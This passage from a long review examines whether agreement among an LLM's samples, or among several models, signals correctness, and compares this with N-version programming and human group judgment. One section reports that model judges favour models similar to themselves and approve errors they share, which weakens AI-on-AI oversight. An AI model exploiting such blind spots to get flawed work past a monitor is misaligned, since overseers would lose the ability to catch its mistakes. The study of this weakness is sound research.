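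Unanimous errors are more common on some material than on other material. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a small Llama 3 model gave identical output in all ten samples for about 12% of its wrong answers on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, so checking for agreement would have raised at least some doubt about most of the errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy scored only 0.58.

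Agreement among samples is least useful for answers the model already gives with high confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) considered only answers to which two small models assigned a probability of at least 95%. For these answers, agreement scored 0.535 and 0.516, while the remaining uncertainty in the models' final layer scored better, at 0.69 and 0.73.

### An audit on hard questions

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared agreement among 50 answers to the same question with whether the most common answer was right. Agreement was the share of the 50 that matched the most common answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The 265,000 samples were collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who each drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which come in three sizes.

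Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was always positive and ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Even if agreement separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the correlation would be below 1, because correctness takes only two values. The maximum is about 0.87 if half the answers are right, and about 0.65 if 17% are right, as for the largest model on AIME. The relationship is therefore somewhat stronger than the correlations appear to show, but it is still weak.

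Agreement was the weakest sign of correctness for the largest model, GPT-4.1, a frontier model when OpenAI released it in 2025. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. The medium-sized model, GPT-4.1 mini, reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those. The larger model's samples agreed more often, but its majority answers were about as accurate overall (48%, against 52% for the smaller model). Ding's figures imply that GPT-4.1 was right about a third of the time when agreement was below 80%, and 52% of the time when it was at least 80%. Agreement was therefore some evidence of correctness, but far too little to justify accepting an answer without checking it.

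The prompt also affected how often high-agreement answers were correct. In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers were wrong 39% of the time when it answered directly and 28% of the time when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Many of the confident errors persisted when the wording of the prompt changed. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran the question, meaning at least 80% agreement and at most 30% of samples right. However, only two or three participants ran each question on average.

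In a multiple-choice test, samples can also agree on a letter because the model favours its position in the list. Repeated sampling with the options in the same order cannot reveal this kind of error. Ding ran 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. After shuffling, majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The majority answer kept the same content across the orders on only 35% of questions for the smaller model and 56% for the larger one. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with the 25% expected if choices were spread evenly.

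Ding notes several limitations of the data. The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, so their runs may not be independent. Nobody recorded the exact model version or the time of each run. Some GPQA questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key, which makes the models look more confidently wrong than they are.

To make up for the missing records, Ding repeated part of the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with known model versions. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did (89% against 82%), and the two models were equally accurate. The differences in how well agreement predicted correctness were too small to be significant. A check on Anthropic's models, with ten samples on each of 48 questions, gave mixed results. Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% of its high-agreement answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 20%.

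### How much follows from a preferred answer

Samples could agree on a wrong answer because the model consistently prefers it on that question, so most independent samples give it. They could also agree more than that preference predicts. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, separated these possibilities in Ding's data.

For each run of 50 samples whose most common answer was wrong, they used the other runs to estimate the model's preferences among answers to that question. They then simulated runs of independent votes from these preferences and kept those that also ended in a wrong answer. The average agreement in these simulated runs, divided by the average agreement in the real ones, is the share of the agreement that the model's preferences explain.

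In GPT-4.1's wrong runs on GPQA, an average of about 87% of the samples agreed with the run's most common answer. The simulation gave about 79%, or roughly nine tenths of that. If the model had spread its wrong votes evenly over the wrong options, agreement would have been under 40%. Across all the GPT-4.1 models and prompts, a stable preference explained 81 to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59 to 78% on AIME.

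The remaining agreement does not show that samples within a run influenced one another, because participants used different prompts, and preferences estimated under one prompt may not hold under another. When Zhang and colleagues let the preferences vary from run to run, the simulation produced more agreement than the real AIME runs had.

Zhang and colleagues also collected new data from five open-weight models, using one fixed procedure and four runs of 32 samples per question. In these data, the stable preference explained all the agreement, as independent sampling under fixed settings predicts. The estimated shares ranged from 100 to 106%, exceeding 100% because the preferences were estimated from few runs. Zhang and colleagues caution that the model families and the collection methods changed together, so their data can't separate the two explanations. But the prediction should hold for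 any model, so varying prompts or unrecorded changes to the model are the likelier source of the agreement left unexplained in the earlier data. The method does not explain where a preference for a wrong answer comes from.

Agreement among samples shows how a model answers a question under a particular prompt, and the answer may change under another prompt. Zhang and colleagues paired runs of GPT-4.1 mini by different participants on the same GPQA questions, and the most common answer differed in 40% of pairs. Even when at least 98% of the samples in one run agreed, the other run had a different most common answer 17% of the time.

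### Where agreement is useful

The results are better on other material. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on mathematics and factual questions, with 100 samples per question. Agreement as a confidence score had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for the probability of the response's words and 0.64 for the confidence the models stated when asked.

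The calibration results differ more by subject. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual rate of right answers, was 0.037 on mathematics and 0.144 on factual questions. In mathematics, answers with 80% agreement were therefore right roughly 80% of the time. The difference may be because a calculation can go wrong in many ways, while a mistaken belief about a fact tends to produce the same answer every time.

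Althoubi also found that agreement was the strongest single signal tested. For the Qwen3 models, it scored 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500 and 0.81 to 0.89 on the other four benchmarks combined. The scores were slightly lower with reasoning on in all four comparisons, as one would expect if reasoning makes wrong answers match more often.

Multiple-choice questions limit how well any such signal can separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. No signal can then distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones better than chance. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of GPQA questions right, and Althoubi calculates that 53% of those correct answers were lucky guesses. The best possible AUROC is then 0.47 + 0.53/2, or about 0.735. Agreement achieved 0.605, which is poor, but less so than a comparison with 1 suggests.

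Agreement is also a good guide to when to stop sampling. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops once a consensus has formed used 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50, with the same error rate. Bahuguna's agreement rule had a similar effect.

Using agreement to decide which questions to pass to another answerer is harder, because agreement must predict correctness and the other answerer must be better. When Ding simulated passing low-agreement GPQA questions to larger GPT-4.1 models, accuracy peaked at 36%, below the 40% from using GPT-4.1 mini for every question. GPT-4.1 alone scored 33% on these questions, so passing it the difficult ones did not help.

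A reliable checker would make better use of agreement among samples. In a thousand questions from the invented set, a vote of five gives 199 wrong answers. Checking the 263 questions without a unanimous vote would find 81 of them, compared with about 52 from checking 263 questions at random. The other 118 wrong answers are unanimous, so checking only disagreements would miss them.

Zollo and colleagues also propose a method that learns confidence scores from pairs of answers without an answer key, and they warn that, like agreement, it fails when a model is consistently wrong. Estimating how often that happens requires checking some unanimous answers too. If a checker examined 100 unanimous answers from the invented set, about 16 would be wrong, which is enough to estimate the share of unanimous answers that are correct to within about seven percentage points. The estimate would hold for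 that model, prompt and kind of question.

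## Whether different models make different mistakes

When all of one model's samples agree on a wrong answer, a second model might still get the question right. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated fewer than a tenth of Qwen2.5-14B's most persistent errors. In larger comparisons, however, models from different companies tend to fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance. A vote across several models usually beats the average model in the panel, but often not the best one.

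### When two models are both wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. The Helm leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options, and the Hugging Face leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

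On Helm, when both models in a pair answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

This measure doesn't show how often two models are both wrong, and it is uninformative on yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match. When models are often wrong together, though, a high value means that the same wrong answer can win a plurality vote.

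Kim and colleagues estimated which features of a model pair were associated with higher agreement. On Hugging Face, when two models of average accuracy with different makers and different base architectures were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. A shared company added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture 7.6. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rose by 13.5 points on Helm and 5 points on Hugging Face. Choosing models from different companies therefore removes only a small part of the overlap, and choosing the best model from each company adds some back.

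Models with different names may also be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both failed on about 22% of Helm's questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Two accurate models often agree because both are right. If each is independently right on 90% of questions, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so their correctness matches on 82% by chance. An older measure, *error consistency*, subtracts this expected overlap from the observed overlap and divides by the largest possible excess. It still counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it doesn't account for how confident each model was.

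Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed a replacement called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It uses the probabilities that the two models give to each option of a question. Multiplying the two probabilities for each option and adding the products gives the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The observed agreement is the average of this chance over all questions.

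The expected agreement describes two unrelated models of the same quality:

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. Then

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

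Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and always answer with full confidence. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If they actually give the same answer on 85% of questions, CAPA is 0.197/0.347, or about 0.57. A CAPA of 0 would mean they agree no more often than unrelated models of the same accuracy, and a CAPA of 1 would mean they always agree.

CAPA's formula assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options, so a tempting wrong option raises the score of any two models that choose it, even if they have nothing else in common. This is the right result for someone planning a vote, because the vote fails whether the questions or the models cause the shared errors. But a high score can reflect the questions as much as the models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*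 (2026) separates the two by comparing how often each pair's wrong answers match with how often the remaining models' wrong answers match on the same questions.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests they used, and within individual subjects. Harder questions showed only slightly more similarity than easier ones, so difficulty did not explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

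To test how similarity affects one model's supervision of another, the same paper had nine models judge whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, without seeing the right answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for the judged models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Kim and colleagues saw how this happens on Helm, where a judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A model that checks subanswers in a decomposition tree has the same weakness.

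Larger models also gained more from *weak-to-strong training*, in which they learn from a smaller model's answers, when the two models had made different mistakes beforehand. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model gained 7.4 points on average over its initial 75.1%. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Goel and colleagues point out that neither result shows that similarity is the cause, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

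### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how much a whole panel gains from including different models. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On two sets of 1,000 questions, MNLI and SNLI, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli took the most common label as the right answer.

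On MNLI, the average error correlation between two judges was 0.39, so by the usual formula the nine judges counted as 2.18 effective votes. They counted as 2.35 on SNLI and 2.48 on AlphaNLI. Five judges already provided 1.96 effective votes on MNLI, and at that correlation no number of judges could provide more than about 2.6. Two models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than two from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60.

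To translate this into accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel whose members vote independently:

1. Sort the questions into three equal groups by how much the human labellers disagreed.
2. For each judge and each group, record how often the judge gives each label when a particular label is right.
3. For each question, draw every judge's vote at random from these frequencies, without regard to the other judges, and take the majority. Repeat 10,000 times.

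The simulated panel scored about 94% on MNLI, and the real one scored 72.0%, a shortfall of 22.0 points. The shortfall was 14.0 points on SNLI and 7.6 on AlphaNLI. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI questions. If they had voted independently, the expected number would have been less than one.

Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall to difficulty, but that figure depends on how one measures difficulty. Within each difficulty group, the simulation gives a judge the same chance of success on every question with the same right label, so a question that people find easy and models find hard counts as evidence of shared error. With ten groups instead of three, the share attributed to difficulty rose to 13.5%. Finer information about which questions are hard for models would raise it further. Shared errors affect the vote the same way whether they come from a habit the judges share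 or from a question that is hard for all of them.

A unanimous verdict from different models was still more reliable than a split one. The nine models agreed on 319 MNLI questions and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% on the rest. But their 9.1% error rate on the unanimous questions is far above the 0.02% that Kohli calculates for independent judges.

Better ways of combining the votes recovered little of the shortfall relative to an independent panel. Kohli tried a standard method that estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, and another that weights judges by their known accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the shortfall on any dataset. A method that also took the correlations into account closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than plain voting on another. No such method can match the independent panel, because votes that repeat one another do not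 contain the missing information.

To compare the models with people, Kohli drew ten of the hundred human labels collected for each question. The ten were worth 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 effective votes on the three sets, about twice the models' figures. The design favours people because the right answer is whatever most people said. Most people are therefore never wrong on any question, while the models can easily share a minority answer. Drawing from pooled labels also removes any habit that one person carries from question to question. The human figures therefore do not show that people share fewer mistakes about facts.

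### Panels against their best member

Kohli's panel gained 0.2 points over its best judge on MNLI and lost to its best judge on the other two sets. A vote can lose to its best member even when no errors are shared, so these losses are weaker evidence of shared error than they may seem. For example, if a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two that are right 70% of the time, and all three err independently, the majority is right 86.8% of the time.

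*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested fifteen models, whose accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged 74.6%. Their vote scored 84.3%, almost ten points above the average but below four of the models. Fifteen independent voters with the same average accuracy would have scored about 98%, and the shortfall of roughly 14 points indicates shared error. Models of similar ability also answered most alike. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

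A panel at Amazon did score higher than all its members. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models, each with three different prompts, judge whether a product's text supported a claim such as "colour: silver". The 21 judges had an average error correlation of 0.36 and were worth about 2.6 effective votes, hardly more than Kohli's panel. The vote scored 95.2%, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge and 88.0% for the average judge. As with the invented sets A and B, panels with similar effective numbers of votes gained very different amounts from voting.

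The comparison somewhat favors the panel, because its votes helped determine the labels used to score it. Scarinci and colleagues accepted a program's label without review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, which settled 88.9% of the labels. An expert checked 400 of these and overturned 12, all on products where the judges had not been unanimous. About 2.1% of all products probably carry a wrong label that counts in the panel's favor, after adjusting for the mix of unanimous and split votes. Correcting these labels would lower the panel's score by about two points. The best judge would lose points where it had agreed with the panel and gain them where it had been right. The panel's three-point lead would vanish only if the best judge had been right on about three quarters of these products, which is unlikely because they misled most of the panel. The lead is therefore probably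 real but smaller than reported.

Two other tests from 2026 found small differences. *From Small to Large* polled twelve models on medical questions, at 10.2 times the cost of using the best one. *BioEVAL* combined the highest-scoring models on a bioengineering test.

| Panel | Best member (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 judges, MNLI | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| 9 judges, SNLI | 84.2 | 77.7 |
| 9 judges, AlphaNLI | 91.2 | 88.7 |
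| 21 judges, product claims | 92.1 | 95.2 |
| 15 models, Colombian law | 90.5 | 84.3 |
| 12 models, medicine | 88.3 | 88.0 |
| Top 3 models, bioengineering | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Top 7 models, bioengineering | 90.0 | 91.1 |

Even the best of all possible committees reached only 89.4% on the medical questions, and nobody could have identified that committee without the answer key. A few hundred graded questions are usually enough to find a single model nearly as good as the best one.

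### Frontier models in 2026

Most of the models in these studies are a year or more behind the frontier. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer ones as judges that pick the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time. Their error correlation was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68), compared with 0.20 for five small open models that were right 66% of the time. The three frontier judges amounted to 1.41 effective votes, and their majority scored 93.3%, hardly better than a single judge. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their majority scored 68.0%, below their average of 71%.

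Adding weak judges raised a panel's effective number of votes but didn't always make its verdicts more accurate. Frontier and small judges had an error correlation of only 0.07. A panel of six frontier judges and five small ones had 3.83 effective votes, but it scored 91.5% on RewardBench, below the three frontier judges alone. On the safety pairs, it scored 71.3%, the best of the panels tested. The correlation is low partly because the two groups err at different rates. If one judge errs on 8% of questions and another on 34%, their error correlation can't exceed about 0.41, even if the weaker judge repeats every mistake of the stronger one.

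Pairwise figures also give little information about questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on open-answer mathematics problems from MATH-500. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). No method that selects one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by choosing one model to trust, can be right on those problems.

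Turkmen and colleagues' statistical model, in which difficulty varies smoothly, had matched the joint errors of twelve models. Fitted to Chen's data, it predicted that all 67 models would fail together on only 2.1% of problems. Its prediction was exact for random pairs of models, but it underestimated joint failures by more as the group grew. A small group of problems that nearly every model gets wrong, like the invented traps, would produce this pattern.

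Question format strongly affected how often all the models failed. Across 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, the 52 models tested never all failed on the same one. Chen then removed the answer options from 79 GPQA questions and had five models grade the free-text answers. All the models failed on 10 of these questions, or 12.7% (95% confidence interval 6% to 22%). With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to guess right, which also helps explain why at least one was right on nearly every Colombian law question. Multiple-choice tests therefore probably understate how often all the models in a panel fail on the subquestions of a decomposition tree.

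### Shared errors or faulty answer keys

All of these figures count an answer as wrong when it differs from the answer key, and keys contain mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) looked at 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 failed the same 160 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong, but in six of those the key was wrong or more than one option was right.

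Near-perfect agreement on a wrong answer is therefore a good reason to check the answer key, but errors in the key do not explain shared errors in general. Bradley calls these cases exceptional, and a typical pair of models in the study both missed about 4,600 questions, so removing these seven would hardly change their agreement. On the 160 questions that every model missed, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, the level expected by chance, to 100%.

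Faulty answer keys matter much more for accurate models, because they cause a larger share of the apparent errors. Suppose that 5% of a two-way test's reference answers are wrong, and that each judge independently makes a real mistake on one question in thirty. Each judge then disagrees with the key on 8% of questions, as the frontier judges on RewardBench do. The formula for ρ gives an error correlation of 0.56, the same as the measured one, even though the judges' real mistakes are independent.

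There is no evidence that 5% of the RewardBench labels are wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But this test used the small open judges, which already disagreed with the key on more than a third of the pairs. For the frontier judges, the measured correlation is an upper estimate, and how far it exceeds the true value is unknown. Faulty answer keys may also partly explain the finding that better models make more similar mistakes, since real errors become rarer as models improve while the faulty keys remain.

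A related problem is that many of Kohli's questions have no clearly right answer. A third of each set came from the questions on which people disagreed most. Of the 51 MNLI questions that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in that third, and on 22 of the 51 no label was chosen by half the people. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's label. Counting such answers as errors gives the key too much credit, which probably accounts for a large part of the 22-point shortfall.

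Even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 effective votes. On the earlier version of RewardBench, which has definite answers, the same panel was worth 1.99 effective votes and fell 6.8 points short of the prediction for independent judges. The judges also shared a bias toward "contradiction". They wrongly gave that answer in about half of the cases where all nine failed, although it was correct for only 16.5% of the questions. The 22-point figure therefore applies to ambiguous questions. For questions with definite answers, 7 points is a better guide, with some allowance for mistakes in the answer key.

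On the Colombian law test, all fifteen models answered the same five questions incorrectly. One question depended on a document missing from the prompt, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point that legal scholars dispute. Dropping all five would raise both the vote's score and the best model's score by about 1.5 points, so they do not explain why the vote lost.

Forecasting questions don't need an answer key, because events settle them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But forecasters can have identical errors without making a mistake. If two of them sensibly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both miss by 70 points.

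### Three models or three samples

Most of these comparisons set a panel against its best member, but someone who already plans to collect several answers to each subquestion has to choose between getting them from one model or from several. Chen compared three samples from the best available model with one answer each from three models of similar quality. On MMLU-Pro, the error correlation was 0.80 between samples of one model and 0.42 between different models. The mixed group scored higher in all 60 ways of splitting the data, by 2.7 points on average. On MATH-500, its advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Scarinci and colleagues found a similar difference of 1.9 points between three models with one prompt and one model with three prompts.

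Voting across different models works only if they are of similar quality. Chen tested every group of three from fifteen models that ranged from cheap to frontier. On average, a group's vote scored 10 points below its best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below on a mixture of easier tests.

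## Shared mistakes among people

Studies with an outside standard of correctness show that people share many mistakes, even though no two of them have had the same education, and that on some questions most people are wrong. In Kohli's comparison, ten human labels were worth about twice as many effective votes as nine models, but Kohli counted the most common human answer as correct, which would miss any mistake that most people made.

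### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write N programs to the same specification, a computer runs them all on each input, and a vote decides the output. The method relies on programs from separate teams failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

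Knight and Leveson had nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The program had to check fifteen conditions, many of them geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the 241 yes-or-no results each produced per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

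The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average was 702 failures per million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs.

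About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Some programmers checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different result in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers.

Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a majority vote of three programs, averaged over every possible group of three, fails on about 37 inputs per million. That is 95% fewer than a single program, but more than thirty times as many as if the programs failed independently.

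### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise. They thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered the test. They also objected that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They said they had found few identical faults in their own experiment.

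Knight and Leveson answered their critics point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that failures were not independent for this one task. Their programs failed far less often than those in the earlier experiments by Avizienis's group for which failure rates were published, although one of those experiments may have used unusually difficult inputs. The experiment that supposedly contradicted theirs had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincided. This difference matters because programs with seemingly unrelated faults can fail on the same input.

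The reply also cites a NASA-led study of twenty programs from four universities, which used a development method close to the one the critics recommended. One of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in it. That study also found that failures were not independent, which is stronger evidence than either side's arguments about method. Neither study used professional programmers, so the size of the effect in industry remained unknown.

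### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers who never meet can still fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, built a model on this idea. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of all the programmers one might have hired whose programs would fail on x. If one picks two programmers at random, their programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs,

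probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

This is the same as the earlier result for repeated samples from one model, except that a population of programmers replaces the model's random choices. The failures are independent only if θ is the same on every input.

In Knight and Leveson's data, pairs of programs failed together on an average of 13 inputs per million. If every input had been equally hard, the average would have been about 0.5. The error correlation between programs is still only about 0.02, far lower than between models, because most failures were not shared.

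Even a small correlation between program failures can make a reliability estimate far too high. In a hypothetical case from Eckhardt and Lee, on 99% of inputs no program fails, and on the rest up to a tenth of programs fail. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take five versions if failures were independent, but it takes seventeen in their model.

More versions always help in that case, because fewer than half of the programmers fail on any given input. If 60% of programmers fail on some inputs, adding versions makes the vote worse on those inputs, just as it does on trap questions. In another invented case, seven versions did better than any larger number.

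In Knight and Leveson's experiment, at most eight of the 27 programs failed on any input, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on all one million inputs. The 200-test acceptance test probably contributed to this, since a programmer with a common misconception that affected many inputs would have failed it and had to fix the program. Most subanswers in a decomposition tree don't have to pass such a test.

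### The same specification given to AI agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. The table compares them with the students' programs. Some of its figures combine the published counts.

| | 27 programs by students | 48 programs by AI agents |
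|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | 18 |
| Chance that another program fails where one has failed | 1.8% | 15% |
| Average failures for a majority of three | 37 | 131 |

The AI agents' programs failed less often than the students' programs, but their failures overlapped more, so voting in threes removed about two thirds of the AI programs' failures and 95% of the students'. Of the 17,296 groups of three, 5,452 failed, which implies that 18 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs. One mistake explains most of this overlap. To check whether three points fit inside a given circle, many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes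 contain them.

The 18 programs covered all three programming languages and came from more than one company's models. But every program from OpenAI's Codex agent that passed the acceptance test was free of failures, so choosing the right agent would have worked better than voting.

This is a rare direct comparison of people and models on the same task, and it suggests that the people made more independent mistakes than the models. But it covers only one task, and a single geometric mistake accounts for most of the difference. The two experiments also generated their random inputs differently, which could affect how often a given fault showed up.

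### When the crowd bets on the favourite

A specification defines what is correct for software. In other kinds of judgment, people may share an intuition that leads most of them to the same wrong answer. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) studied one such intuition among American football fans, who wagered more than $20,000 over a season.

The fans bet against a point spread, so a bet on the favourite paid only if the favourite won by more than a set number of points. Simmons and colleagues used spreads that put favourites at a disadvantage, so the underdog was more often the better choice. The fans still chose favourites more often, even when they knew about the disadvantage. This bias grew over the season, although the fans saw the results. Simmons and colleagues think the fans interpreted their wins and losses in ways that reinforced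 their trust in their intuition.

The bias disappeared when fans estimated the margin of victory. This estimate implies a bet, because anyone who expects the favourite to win by more than the spread should back it. The bias therefore depended on how the question was asked, and a larger crowd would have made the biased answer more stable but no better.

### Following the more confident person

A group that disagrees often follows whoever seems most certain. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested this rule without letting participants confer. He paired people who had worked alone and, on each question, took the more confident person's answer, after adjusting for differences in people's overall confidence.

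On a visual task in which people had to find the odd item out, the better member of each pair of people was right 67.8% of the time on average, and the confidence rule was right 69.9% of the time. In other experiments, people judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. Koriat deliberately included many comparisons that most people get wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over both tasks.

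| | Items most people get right | Items most people get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better member of the pair | 82.5 | 26.6 |
| More confident member on each item | 85.9 | 19.9 |
| Less confident member on each item | 79.2 | 31.9 |

On the second kind of item, following the less confident person would have been better. Koriat explains this by supposing that people draw on a shared stock of clues and feel confident when most of the clues they happen to think of point the same way. Confidence then shows how popular an answer is, so it is a good guide to the truth only where the popular answer is right. Someone who doesn't know which kind of item they have can't tell whether to trust the confident person. The "surprisingly popular" rule, which also uses people's predictions of each other's answers, is one attempt to solve this problem.

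Discussion did not correct shared mistakes either. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015), forty pairs of students first judged each pair of lines separately and then discussed it until they agreed. Discussion raised accuracy on the items that most people get right and lowered it on misleading items, which most people get wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 57.7% to 57.2%. When the students agreed on a wrong answer to a misleading item, their average confidence rose from 72 to 80 on a scale that ended at 100. A second experiment with geography questions showed the same pattern.

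The answers to these questions were hard to prove to someone else. Koriat cites work by Trouche and colleagues on reasoning problems, in which people often adopted the right answer after hearing a good argument for it, even if its supporter was less confident. Discussion may therefore help more with subquestions that have checkable steps than with judgments and remembered facts.

The 2015 results also allow an estimate of the error correlation between people. Before discussion, the two students in a pair agreed on 66.6% of the line items, which at their average accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. The correlation for the geography questions was about 0.22. Both values are below the 0.39 that Kohli found between model judges, but they depend heavily on how many misleading items Koriat chose to include, so they are weak evidence about people in general.

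### Asking one person twice

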